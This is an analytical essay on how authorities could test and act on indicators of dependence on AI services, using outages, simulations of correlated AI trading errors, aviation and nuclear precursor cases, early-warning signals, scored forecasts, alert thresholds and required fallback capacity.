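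The authority should therefore count outages as well as firms. A useless indicator would have roughly an even chance of an AUC above 0.5 in any one outage. The probability of this happening in all of three independent outages is 1 in 8, and in all of five it is 1 in 32. So the authority would want about five separate outages before it ruled out luck, even if each one hit thousands of firms.

One failure can disrupt several providers at once. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT along with other services. An authority that counted failures by provider could count one such event several times.

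### Waiting hides dependence

A short outage may do no visible damage because firms wait for service to return. Alder and Birch each receive 1,000 new claims a day. Without AI, Alder can settle 800 of them and Birch 300. Suppose both settle the oldest claims first and customers accept a wait of one working day. When service returns, Birch has settled only the claims from the first 30% of the outage, so its oldest unsettled claim has waited for 70% of the outage, compared with 20% for Alder's. Birch therefore misses its first deadline only if the outage lasts more than about 1.4 working days, and Alder only if it lasts more than five.

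The 709 disruptions in Wu's register cover about 2,590 hours, an average of less than four hours each. In an outage that short, neither insurer would have late claims, so the test would show no difference between a firm with a good fallback and one with almost none.

The authority can learn more from short outages by measuring the backlog when the service returns. If the working day has eight hours, a two-hour outage leaves Alder 50 claims behind and Birch 175. Each firm has room for 25 extra claims an hour, so Alder catches up in two hours and Birch in seven. Ordinary variation in the number of claims could hide such a small difference at a single firm, but probably not across many firms.

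When workers lose access to AI, a firm's records would show the tasks they postpone but might miss longer hours and lower-quality work. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study was over. One adjusted her schedule or worked overtime because finding material took much longer, and another stopped polishing her English emails.

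The researchers used a questionnaire on dependence to choose the participants. They did not test whether higher scores went with greater disruption, and could not have done so reliably with ten people and no comparison group. One participant said she would have stayed out of the study if she'd had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Voluntary tests may lose the most dependent people in the same way, so an authority that relied on volunteers would probably underestimate dependence.

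### Firms change after an outage

People also adapt while a service is down. Programmers in Italy searched for ways around the ban within days, and the effects that Kreitmeir and Raschky found for less experienced users were already shrinking by the third working day. The daily harm from a long withdrawal may therefore fall as users find substitutes. But postponed work does more harm the longer it waits, since a hospital can postpone an analysis for an afternoon but not for a month. An authority that multiplied the harm from a one-day outage by 30 could therefore overestimate or underestimate the harm from a month-long one.

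Firms adapt after an outage, which makes the next test harder. Suppose the first outage alarms Birch so much that it restores its old software, and its dependence gap falls from 70 points to 20. When the provider fails again, Birch loses little. The indicator looks wrong about Birch if it is scored against the old reading, so the authority needs a new reading before every outage. Another firm that got through four hours by waiting may instead decide that it doesn't need a fallback, and its gap may grow.

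Testing on outages can also mislead when the outages were mild because firms had prepared for them. If an authority publishes the scores and the worst firms improve, later outages will show little difference between firms, and a useful indicator will seem to have lost its predictive power, as can happen with financial indicators. For AI, the authority can partly check this explanation by looking up which firms changed their fallbacks after they saw their scores.

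### Sudden loss and slow loss

Of the four candidate events, outages and bans test only the sudden loss of a service, so they provide little evidence about errors in a model that keeps running.

Outages could help to track the loss of skill. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models a financial market in which investors' own judgement deteriorates as they rely on AI, so that the market does not return to its old state when they try to rely on it less. Part of the estimate is how strongly AI predictions affect the prices they predict. Meng and Chen say that establishing cause and effect would require an outside disruption of those predictions, which an outage would provide. A single outage would show how well investors could work without AI on that day, but not whether they had become worse at it. An authority that measured the backlog after similar outages every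 year could see whether the same number of hours without AI was doing more damage than before.

The gradual loss of human influence would leave no such trace. During an outage, people make decisions themselves for a few hours, usually following rules and priorities that were already in place. Officials could cope well with every outage while AI systems gained more and more influence over those rules.

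## Testing by simulation, other technologies and forecasts

An authority needs evidence beyond outages and bans to assess candidate events other than the sudden loss of a service, and losses larger than any so far. It can simulate crises, study older technologies that people came to depend on, estimate how close near misses came to disaster, or ask forecasters about events whose outcomes will soon be known.

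### Simulated crises

An economist can use a simulation to generate as many crises as she needs to test an indicator. She writes rules for how firms use AI, runs the model for thousands of simulated years, and scores the indicator against the resulting crises as she would against historical ones.

A high score in a simulation may mean very little. If the modeller sets each firm's loss in an outage equal to its dependence gap, the gap will get a perfect AUC by construction. The test is more informative if the model includes something that the indicator leaves out, such as ten insurers that all rely on the same staffing agency. The indicator passes if it still ranks firms or sectors correctly under a wide range of plausible settings, and fails if a modest change in the settings reverses the ranking.

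Meng and Chen estimate the settings of their model of financial markets from data. In the model, some investors value an asset with AI and others use their own judgement. The human investors' errors are independent and largely cancel out, but AI systems trained on similar data share some of their errors. When they all become too pessimistic, they sell together and the price falls. The lower price does real harm, for example by making credit more expensive. The developers then retrain the systems on data from the fall, which makes them more pessimistic still. Meng and Chen summarize this loop in two formulas:

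```
r           =  (φ × ρ × β) / λ′
multiplier  =  1 / (1 − r)
```

- φ (phi) is AI adoption, the share of investors who use AI.
- ρ (rho) is the signal correlation, which measures how far the AI systems' errors are shared. A signal here is a trader's estimate of an asset's value, not a warning.
- β (beta) is the feedback, the part of a pricing error that passes into the asset's real value.
- λ′ (lambda prime) is the price impact, or how much trading moves the price.

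The coupling r is each round's loss as a fraction of the previous round's loss. If r is 0.35, a loss of 100 causes further losses of 35, then 12, then 4 and so on, for a total of about 154. If r is 0.15, the total is about 118.

Meng and Chen estimate adoption at 0.70, correlation at 0.60 and feedback at 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, so AI would amplify extreme losses by 18–54%. If price impact is 0.5, their correlation and feedback estimates imply that doubling adoption from 35% to 70% would more than double the extra loss, from 13% to 31%.

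All three estimates are open to doubt. Meng and Chen infer adoption from the growing similarity of the portfolios that American investment managers report each quarter. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in the years to 2022. Portfolios can also converge because index funds grow or a few technology companies dominate the market. Meng and Chen run checks for both, but call their causal evidence only suggestive. The estimate is also partly circular, because it infers adoption from the similarity that the model predicts adoption will produce. The comparison ends in 2022, just as generative AI came into wide use.

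The correlation comes from the finding that AI investors' returns differ from one another 36% less than other investors' returns do. In the model, this difference is proportional to 1 − ρ², so 1 − ρ² = 0.64 and ρ = 0.60. This assumes that the errors AI investors don't share are as large as human errors. If the unshared errors had 20% less variance, ρ would be about 0.45.

The feedback of 0.28 is a reduced-form figure, which means it describes a pattern in the data without separating its causes. It measures how long share prices stay away from the values implied by analysts' forecasts. Meng and Chen concede that prices would also stay away from those values if investors took time to digest news.

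Another problem is that Meng and Chen do not list price impact among the parameters they can estimate. The other three multiply to 0.118, so r can range from 0.15 to 0.35 only if price impact ranges from 0.78 down to 0.34. In their formulas, more AI adoption lowers price impact, which raises r. They describe this as the market losing depth, which is puzzling because they define price impact as the inverse of depth. A lower value should therefore mean a deeper market, in which trades move prices less.

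Meng and Chen propose an indicator called the AI Monoculture Index, which is the product of adoption, correlation and feedback. Its current reading would be 0.118. They say that the index maps directly onto the multiplier, but because price impact is uncertain, the same reading is compatible with extra losses of 18% or 54%. The index also has no term for fallback capacity.

The model did pass one test. Investors who get into trouble by borrowing too much sell at different speeds, so their returns spread out. If AI investors make the same errors in calm and stressed markets, the spread of their returns should stay the same. Meng and Chen found that it was 1.08 times as large under stress, which is not reliably different from 1, while among other investors it was 1.41 times as large. But the data contain few stressed quarters, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

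Correlations measured in calm times may also be misleading. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) distinguishes AI traders that happen to make similar forecasts from those that represent the market the same way. The latter may seem to disagree until a crisis, when their forecasts converge. To isolate the effect of shared representation, the paper simulates groups whose forecasts overlap equally but whose representations differ.

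Other models do not yet produce better numbers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a minimum level of extreme loss for AI agents built on one shared model, which adding more agents does not reduce. Nagaraj and Lee, both Federal Reserve economists, describe their numbers as illustrative and matching them to real data as the central open problem.

### Why leaving can be harder than entering

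Meng and Chen's model also explains why dependence could persist after its causes have gone. A fund manager who does badly is more likely to lose her job if she rejected AI than if she failed along with everyone else. As this career pressure grows, more managers adopt AI, which makes rejecting it riskier for the rest. Adoption jumps when the pressure reaches a critical level.

Meanwhile, the managers' own judgement deteriorates. In each period, the variance of their errors is multiplied by 1 + κ × reliance, where κ (kappa) is the rate of skill decay. Meng and Chen set κ to 0.02, so at a reliance of one half the variance grows by 1% a period and doubles in about 70 periods. If career pressure later falls back to the critical level, managers stay with AI because their own judgement is now worse than when they switched. The pressure has to fall further before they go back to relying on themselves.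 In a simulation of 500 institutions, the move into AI took about eight years and the move back took more than 15.

If skill doesn't decay, the two critical levels coincide and managers return as easily as they left. The result therefore depends on the assumption that skill decays, which the evidence from colonoscopy leaves open. The simulation also gives a reason for caution about the estimates, because adoption started at 10% and levelled off at about 40%, well below the 70% that Meng and Chen infer for real investors.

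### Pilots and a faulty update

Older technologies let researchers study real outcomes instead of simulated ones, and airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 active airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off parts of the automation.

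The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. On arrival, flying without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. They did much worse at the mental work. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, seven pilots misjudged the point for abandoning a landing by two nautical miles or more, and only one of the 16 made no navigation errors. When the researchers secretly gave the pilots a faulty altimeter, 12 followed it away from their altitude.

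Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so the study cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost or how quickly. An older experiment they cite supports their reading. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and similar mental skills had declined significantly.

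A drill with routine work may overstate an authority's fallback capacity, because the ability to notice that something is wrong may fade before routine skills do. Alder should therefore include some strange claims when it rehearses without its AI system. Self-reports are also weak evidence. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. A measure of attention predicted performance better, since pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). With only 16 pilots, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

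Aviation also had accidents to learn from. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes reforms that began in the late 1970s and became normal practice only by the late 1990s, after many investigations showed that safety required investment in people as well as technology. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the American regulator now tells airlines that pilots must keep up their manual skills and check what the automation does. Few users of AI face a comparable requirement.

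The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is closer to an AI outage because it hit thousands of organisations at once. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to computers running Windows and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, and many needed repair by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days, while rival airlines that had also lost computers recovered sooner.

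Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them were in airports, hospitals and banks. A concentration index that counted machines would have given this supplier a negligible score and failed the test, while one that counted critical work could have passed. No authority had recorded airlines' fallback capacity beforehand, so this case can't be used to test whether a dependence gap would have singled out Delta.

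| Feature | Cockpit automation | CrowdStrike | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many users can fail at once | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Users notice the failure | Not always | At once | Outages yes, errors often not |
| The supplier can repair it centrally | No | Only partly | Usually |
| Users must practise working without it | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |

An indicator passes this kind of test if the same formula, applied to records made before a failure, gives higher scores to the organisations that suffered most, and does so better than market share or self-reported preparation would have. The choice of cases can distort the result, because people remember technologies that failed dramatically. An authority should draw up its list of technologies before looking at how they turned out, and include some that people came to depend on without disaster, such as pocket calculators.

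### Near misses

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem because there were too few severe accidents to estimate their frequency by counting. In 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to study precursors, which are partial failures that could have damaged a reactor core if other things had also gone wrong.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts work out the probability that a failure would have led to core damage. In 1996, for example, a short circuit cut the Catawba 2 reactor off from the grid, and one of its emergency generators failed to supply power for almost two and a half hours. No core damage followed, but the NRC puts its probability at 1 in 500. A failure generally counts as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor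 if it is at least one in a thousand.

Precursor analysis estimates how often disasters should happen from a record that contains almost none. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes the first analysis, which examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. The estimated rate of severe core damage was 0.0023 per reactor-year for that period and 0.00016 for 1980–81. Sattison attributes the drop partly to more reliable systems and added protection.

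Later history provides a rough check. A hundred reactors running for 45 years would have had about ten such accidents at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower rate. American power reactors have had none since 1979, which is compatible with the lower estimate. The higher estimate may still have been right for the 1970s, before the safety improvements. However, Sattison warns that analysts changed their models and selection rules too often for the reports to show an overall trend.

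The same method could be applied to AI outages. Suppose that in one year an authority records three failures, each affecting at least a fifth of a critical field. Under the sample dating rule, a failure becomes an event if it lasts 48 hours and makes at least 25% of the field's work late. The probabilities are invented:

| Failure | Chance of lasting 48 hours | Chance that 25% of work is late | Chance of an event |
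|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' AI fails for 6 hours | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Payment firms' AI fails for 20 hours | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Insurers' AI fails for 60 hours and 20% of claims are late | 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the third case, the 10% is the chance that the same outage would have crossed the threshold under slightly different conditions, such as a busier week. The probabilities add up to 0.13 events a year, or about one every eight years. If the chance for the insurers were 5% instead of 10%, the estimate would be one every 12 or 13 years.

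The nuclear figures are just as sensitive to a few cases. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors over ten years, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk.

To test a dependence index, the authority would check whether sectors with high readings later had dangerous near misses more often. Analysts must use backlogs from real outages, not the index, to estimate the chance that work will be late. They can also check their probabilities against how often milder events happen. If their method implies two 24-hour outages a year and ten occur, the method has failed.

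The nuclear programme depends on complete reporting. The law requires American plants to report such failures, and resident inspectors would notice if they did not, so Sattison calls compliance virtually absolute. AI providers publish status reports, but no authority has inspectors at the hospitals and insurers that use their services. Even a complete record would give little warning of a kind of disaster that the analysts had not imagined.

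### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs that do not depend on a detailed model of the system. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, reviewed evidence that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. They call this critical slowing down. In a simple version, the distance x of a system from its normal state follows this rule:

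```
x(next day)  =  a × x(today)  +  random disturbance
variance of x  =  variance of the disturbances / (1 − a²)
```

If a is 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone after a day. If a is 0.9, half is gone only after nearly a week, and the variance is about four times as large. Rising variance and increasing similarity from one day to the next can therefore be signs that recovery is slowing.

A backlog of work behaves somewhat like this. If Birch can process 200 extra claims a day, it needs three and a half days to catch up after a one-day outage. If it cuts staff until it can process only 50 extra, it needs 14 days, and with no spare capacity it never catches up. The yearly backlog measurements that could reveal lost skill would therefore also show whether recovery was slowing.

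The main published objection is that the indicators can give false positives. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance. The usual warning signs appeared too often in the runs that collapsed, even though no tipping point was approaching. A run that chance has pushed steadily towards collapse can look like one that is recovering slowly. Studying only past collapses therefore makes the signs seem more reliable than they are.

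Searching many series makes false alarms more likely. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, applying it to 20 independent sectors gives a 64% chance of at least one. Backlogs may also last longer for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a shortage of staff. Slower recovery would pass as a warning sign if it appeared in the sectors that a later large outage hit hardest and not in the others. It cannot warn of a sudden ban or a faulty update, because these come from outside and recovery need not slow before them.

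### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasters can give probabilities for AI events that have never happened, but an authority cannot score a forecast of a disaster in 2050 until then. It can score forecasts of intermediate outcomes, milder or earlier events that would be more likely if dependence were dangerous. One such question might be:

*Will British organisations lose access to any of the three AI models that British financial firms use most, for at least 24 hours in a row, during 2027?*

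Before anyone answers, the authority has to name the three models, decide whether a partial failure counts, and say which records will settle the answer. It then scores the answers with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The score for one question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better:

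| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

A forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes it is 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 when she reports 30%, and 0.25 when she reports 10% or 50%.

To test an indicator, the authority can give its readings to one group of forecasters and withhold them from a similar group. Both groups should forecast outcomes that dependence on AI could affect, such as whether a sector will clear its next backlog within two days. Suppose that over 40 questions the group with the readings has an average error score of 0.16 and the other group 0.20, so the indicator seems to have removed a fifth of the error. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across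 questions, its standard error is 0.024, and the improvement could still be luck. At that rate, the improvement would reach two standard errors after about 56 questions. The indicator fails if the group that sees it does no better over a long series.

Scores barely distinguish good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If an event has a true probability of 1% a year, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible can expect 0.0100. Telling them apart by score would take centuries. Authorities therefore also need to ask forecasters questions about more common events, but someone who is good at predicting day-long outages may not be good at predicting a month-long ban.

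Good forecasters and specialists can disagree about the most distant events with no prospect of scoring their forecasts to see who was more accurate. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

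### What each method can test

Gradual disempowerment remains almost out of reach. For the other three events, the methods cover different ground:

| Method | Sudden loss of a service | Common error in a model | Lost skill | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes, if the rules do not contain the index | In finance, with doubtful estimates | Effects of an assumed decay | Possible paths only |
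| Other technologies | CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike, but its error was obvious | Pilots | No close case |
| Near misses | Yes, with complete reporting | Only errors that someone finds | Failed drills | No |
| Slow recovery | Lack of spare capacity, not the trigger | No | Repeated drills | No repeated shocks to measure |
| Scored forecasts | Yes, within a year or two | Yes, if audits settle the answer | Yes, from drill results | Milestones only |

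## Setting thresholds and acting on the signal

Outages, drills and near misses can show whether firms with a larger dependence gap lose more when their AI fails. But there will not soon be enough of these events to show how often a given threshold would have been wrong, so an authority that wants to act on the indicator has to choose a threshold without knowing its error rate.

### Choosing between two thresholds

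Suppose that experts use a few outages and some simulations to estimate how two thresholds for an AI indicator would perform. The lower one, X, would miss 20% of events and give false alarms in 50% of normal periods. The higher one, Y, would miss 50% of events and give false alarms in only 10% of normal periods. With the loss function that weighs missed events by θ and false alarms by 1 − θ, the comparison is:

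```
loss with X  =  0.2θ + 0.5(1 − θ)  =  0.5 − 0.3θ
loss with Y  =  0.5θ + 0.1(1 − θ)  =  0.1 + 0.4θ

X is better when  0.7θ > 0.4,  so when  θ > 0.57
```

The authority doesn't need an exact weight, only a view on whether its weight is above or below 0.57. It should also compare both thresholds with never acting and with acting all the time:

| Weight on missed events (θ) | Best choice |
|---|---|
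| Below 0.17 | Never act |
| 0.17 to 0.57 | Threshold Y |
| 0.57 to 0.71 | Threshold X |
| Above 0.71 | Act all the time |

The boundaries depend on the experts' estimates. If X gave false alarms in 40% of normal periods, it would be better than Y at weights of 0.50 or more. If it gave them in 60%, it would be better only at weights of 0.63 or more. This uncertainty affects the choice for an authority whose weight is 0.55, but not for one whose weight is 0.3.

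### What the weight expresses

The weight combines two judgements, one about harm and one about how often events occur:

```
θ / (1 − θ)  =  prior odds × (harm of a miss / harm of a false alarm)
```

At a weight of 0.57, the left side is 4/3. If one quarter in 20 comes shortly before an event, the prior odds are 1 to 19, and X is the better threshold if a quarter of missing warning does more than about 25 times as much harm as a quarter of needless alarm. If only one quarter in 100 comes before an event, the missing warning has to do more than about 130 times as much harm. People who agree about the harm can therefore still disagree about the weight if they expect events at different rates.

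Weighing the harm of missed events against that of false alarms is a value judgment, partly because different people bear each. Hospitals and insurers pay for staff and software they turn out not to need when an alarm is false, while patients and claimants suffer most from a missed event. An authority that listens mainly to the firms it supervises will probably give missed events too little weight.

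Missed crises get more weight when the harm is irreversible. A hospital can't undo a death the way an insurer can make up for a late claim by paying interest. Reversibility also matters for the precautions. Birch can let reserve staff go next year if they prove unnecessary, but rebuilding lost skills may take years. Acting too early therefore usually leaves the authority more options than acting too late.

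But false alarms can do irreversible harm as well. In the colonoscopy trials, doctors found adenomas more often with AI than without it. An authority that responded to a false alarm by making hospitals use AI less could cause missed cancers. This is a reason to add fallback instead, which lets hospitals keep the tool.

### Why no threshold gives a probability

Even if the experts' error rates were exactly right, a signal would not tell the authority how likely an event is. The odds after a signal are the prior odds divided by the noise-to-signal ratio, which is 0.625 for X and 0.2 for Y:

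| Share of quarters that come before an event | Probability after a signal at X | Probability after a signal at Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 24% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 8% | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 5% |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI, so the authority should not publish a probability of crisis. It can publish a conditional estimate, such as the share of hospital work that would miss its deadline if the most widely used model failed tomorrow. Estimating that share requires data on reliance and fallback options, but not a base rate for crises.

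### Amber and red

A conditional figure also lets the authority set thresholds without counting errors. It can decide how much late work a country should be prepared to tolerate and derive the threshold from that. The illustrative rule for dating AI events requires 25% of a field's normal daily work to miss its deadline, so red could start at 25%. Suppose hospitals have a dependence gap of 40 percentage points, and 60% of the unprotected work relies on one model. If that model failed, 24% of all critical work would be late (40% × 60%), just below the red threshold.

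Amber should start early enough for firms to react. If the reading has been rising by 5 points a year and firms need two years to restore a fallback, amber should start 10 points below red, at 15%.

| Level | Work that would be late | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 15% | Firms keep the default fallback and test it every year |
| Amber | 15% to 25% | The authority checks the data, holds unannounced drills and asks the most exposed firms for more fallback |
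| Red | 25% or more | Firms must hold much more fallback, and the authority limits new critical work on the shared model |

Two levels make sense because cheap responses justify more false alarms than expensive ones. Suppose the authority's weight for the red response is 0.4, which favours threshold Y. If the amber response costs a fifth as much and prevents half as much damage, it prevents 2.5 times as much damage per pound. This raises the left side of the formula for the weight from 0.67 to 1.67, and the weight from 0.4 to 0.63, which favours X. The authority should therefore use X for amber and Y for red, even though its values are the same for both.

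The levels also need rules for noisy data. With 105 answers from a random sample of firms, a reading of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a single survey can't reliably separate high amber from red. To stop the signal from switching on and off, the authority could raise the level after one high reading but lower it only after two low ones. A yearly survey is also too slow to catch sudden changes. For AI developers, Mehta proposes that slow measures set the basic requirement and that certain events, such as a model crossing a danger threshold declared in advance, tighten it at once. For dependence on AI, such an event might be a large provider's warning that it is running out of money.

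### How authorities act on the credit gap

Financial authorities have had to decide how to act on an uncertain signal since the Basel Committee introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. Under the committee's principle of guided discretion, officials start from the buffer that the Basel rule suggests, weigh other evidence, then set a rate and explain it. For example, an authority that leaves the buffer at zero when the credit-to-GDP gap is 8 percentage points has to say why.

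The buffer suggested by the Basel rule has had little influence in Europe. The Austrian central bank working paper *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) compares the buffers that authorities in the EU, Norway and Iceland announced from 2015 to 2023 with those the rule had suggested two quarters earlier. If authorities had followed the rule, the actual buffer would have risen by about one point for each one-point increase in the suggested buffer. The estimated change was −0.03 points, which is not reliably different from zero.

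Döme and Sigmund also tested the additional indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends, including house prices, loan growth and the current account. They conclude that these did not drive decisions either, though faster growth in household loans was associated with higher buffers in some versions of the analysis.

The authorities rarely had reason under the rule to raise their buffers. The credit gap was below −5 points in at least three quarters of the observations, so the suggested buffer was zero. Much of the disagreement probably comes from authorities that built a buffer anyway. That differs from ignoring a warning, and it may have been justified, since the gap can stay negative for years after a boom.

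Who paid for supervision seemed to matter more to the size of buffers than the credit gap did. Buffers were up to about half a percentage point higher where banks did not help to fund their supervisors. Döme and Sigmund suggest that banks may influence supervisors they pay for, or that such supervisors may be underfunded. The evidence is limited, because the comparison covers fewer than 30 countries and Sweden is the only one where the government alone pays for supervision. Still, a country that sets up an authority for AI dependence should be cautious about funding it with fees from AI providers.

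### Would the rule have worked before 2008?

Döme and Sigmund also calculated that, if the Basel rule had existed before the global financial crisis, it would have required banks in the EU to hold about €290 billion of extra capital by the end of 2006. Governments spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017. This suggests that a mechanical response to an imperfect indicator could have raised enough capital to cover all of that support.

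The estimate is an upper limit, as Döme and Sigmund acknowledge. They assume that banks would have added the full amount to their existing capital, although some held more than the minimum and could have used the excess. Higher requirements might also have slowed lending, which would have lowered later requirements.

Timing is another difficulty because banks get up to a year to meet an increase. They might not have had to hold the full amount until the end of 2007, after the crisis had started. The requirement calculated for the end of 2005, which they would have had to meet by the end of 2006, was about €235 billion.

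The totals also don't show where the capital would have been. In 2005 and 2006 the rule would have required no buffer in Germany, whose banks then got into trouble through investments abroad. Extra capital in Spanish banks would not have helped the German ones. A national average for AI would have the same problem if spare capacity at insurers offset a lack of it in hospitals.

### A buffer that does not wait for a signal

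Many authorities now ask banks to hold some of the buffer even when officials judge risk to be neither low nor high. This is called a positive neutral buffer.

The COVID-19 pandemic was one reason for the change. Many countries had negative credit gaps and low buffers between 2015 and 2019, so they had little or no capital to release when the pandemic, a shock unrelated to credit, struck in 2020. Germany announced a 0.25% buffer in 2019 but cancelled it in March 2020, before banks had to meet it. An authority that had waited for its indicator to signal would have been unprepared for a shock that the indicator was not designed to predict.

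Döme and Sigmund count nine European countries that had adopted a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer by the end of 2023, including the Czech Republic, Sweden, Norway and Ireland. Their buffers were about one percentage point higher than those of other countries. The gap is partly true by definition, since a country that promises a positive rate in normal times will usually have one. In *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer*, the Basel Committee (2024) reported that a growing number of jurisdictions had chosen such a buffer voluntarily. The Committee supports authorities' ability to set one, but the report does not require members to do so and takes no position on whether the approach is better than other tools.

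### Default fallback for AI

The closest counterpart for AI would be to require every critical service to keep a minimum amount of tested fallback, and to raise that minimum when the indicator rises. The table shows how Birch would fare under illustrative requirements in the five-day outage from the first example.

| Fallback for AI-supported claims | Claims settled per day in the outage | Backlog after five days | Working days to clear it |
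|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (Birch today) | 300 | 3,500 | 17.5 |
| 40% (default) | 520 | 2,400 | 12 |
| 60% (amber) | 680 | 1,600 | 8 |
| 75% (red) | 800 | 1,000 | 5 |

Alder can already cover 75%, so it would not have to do anything more at any level. To meet the default, Birch would need to be able to settle 220 more claims a day without AI. If one person can settle 20 a day, Birch would need 11 more trained staff, who could check the AI system's decisions on normal days.

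The authority can defend the default without knowing the probability of an outage. Suppose Birch's reserve costs £600,000 a year and would save customers and the firm £6 million in a five-day outage. The reserve pays for itself if such outages happen, on average, more than once every ten years. Officials only have to judge whether they are more frequent than that, and four years without an AI crisis is not enough evidence to decide.

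The default fallback should cover whatever takes longest to rebuild, above all people who still know the work and records of how well they did it before AI. The extra fallback for amber and red can be things that firms can arrange within months, such as overtime agreements or a contract with a second provider. The authority also shouldn't let firms drop below the default after a few calm years, because a hospital can't recover a generation of experienced nurses the way a bank can raise capital again fairly quickly in good times.

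Nagaraj and Lee explain why fallback can't work exactly like capital. Capital is money, so a bank can use it against a loss from any source. Precautions against AI failures can't substitute for one another this way, and the harms they protect against have no common unit. Alder's claims handlers, for example, can't take over a payment system. The authority should therefore set a separate fallback requirement for each critical service and not let a firm average across them.

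Firms also have to be willing to use the fallback. Döme and Sigmund cite evidence that banks keep lending more readily in a crisis when the authority formally releases a buffer than when they have to decide for themselves to fall below a requirement. An insurer might similarly keep a faulty AI system running because it fears a fine for the delays that manual work would cause. The authority could announce in advance that it will extend deadlines for firms that switch to their fallback during a serious failure.

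### Can monitoring help if everyone relies on one model?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that watching for trouble cannot remove the risk of shared reliance on one model. They consider a large number of AI agents that can take irreversible actions, such as a transfer that nobody can reverse. In their example there is a 3% probability of a shared fault, for instance after a bad update. The fault raises the chance that an exposed agent takes a catastrophic action from 1% to 50%. They then calculate the average harm per agent across the worst 5% of cases, where one catastrophic action counts as 1:

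```
harm in the worst 5%  =  0.01 + 0.294 × exposed share × (1 − prevention)
```

The exposed share is the proportion of agents that the shared fault can reach. Prevention runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the system's design stops exposed agents from taking the action. With every agent exposed and no prevention, the harm is 0.304. Halving the exposed share lowers it to 0.157. Better detection doesn't lower the harm, because the formula doesn't include detection. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that authorities have to limit shared dependence on any single model beforehand.

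This conclusion rests partly on an assumption, because the paper defines the actions as irreversible and detection as happening afterwards. It accepts that detection works well for reversible harm. Late claims are reversible, as are most of the delays that the dependence gap measures.

An authority reads an indicator of dependence before anything has failed, and the indicator includes the quantity the authority wants to limit, so it isn't detection in their sense either. A rule that no model may support more than 30% of a country's hospital work can't be enforced unless somebody measures each model's share. Individual firms are unlikely to limit their own dependence enough, because each pays for its own precautions while others share the benefit, as Nagaraj and Lee show for security against attacks.

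Monitoring would still be needed if the use of shared models were limited. In another of their examples, the agents share no model and each agent's own errors are independent, but the agents follow one another more closely under stress. Average harm is 0.173, and in the worst 5% of cases it is 0.292. A cap on each model's market share would not reduce this harm.

The objection still holds for irreversible actions. Birch's reserve staff can't retrieve money that an AI agent has already sent abroad. For such actions the authority needs to change the design of the system, and Nagaraj and Lee give examples. Developers can send an update to a small group of users first, so that a fault reaches few of them. If a tenth of the agents are exposed, the harm in the formula falls to 0.039. Firms can route large irrevocable payments through a separate process without agents, and hospitals can require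 a clinician's approval for high-risk decisions. If the harm is severe enough to push the weight on missed events above 0.71, the authority should require these measures at all times instead of waiting for red.

### False assurance

An indicator could do harm by reassuring people. Mehta sensibly proposes treating the measures as provisional, but officials and journalists may forget this once the indicator shows green every year.

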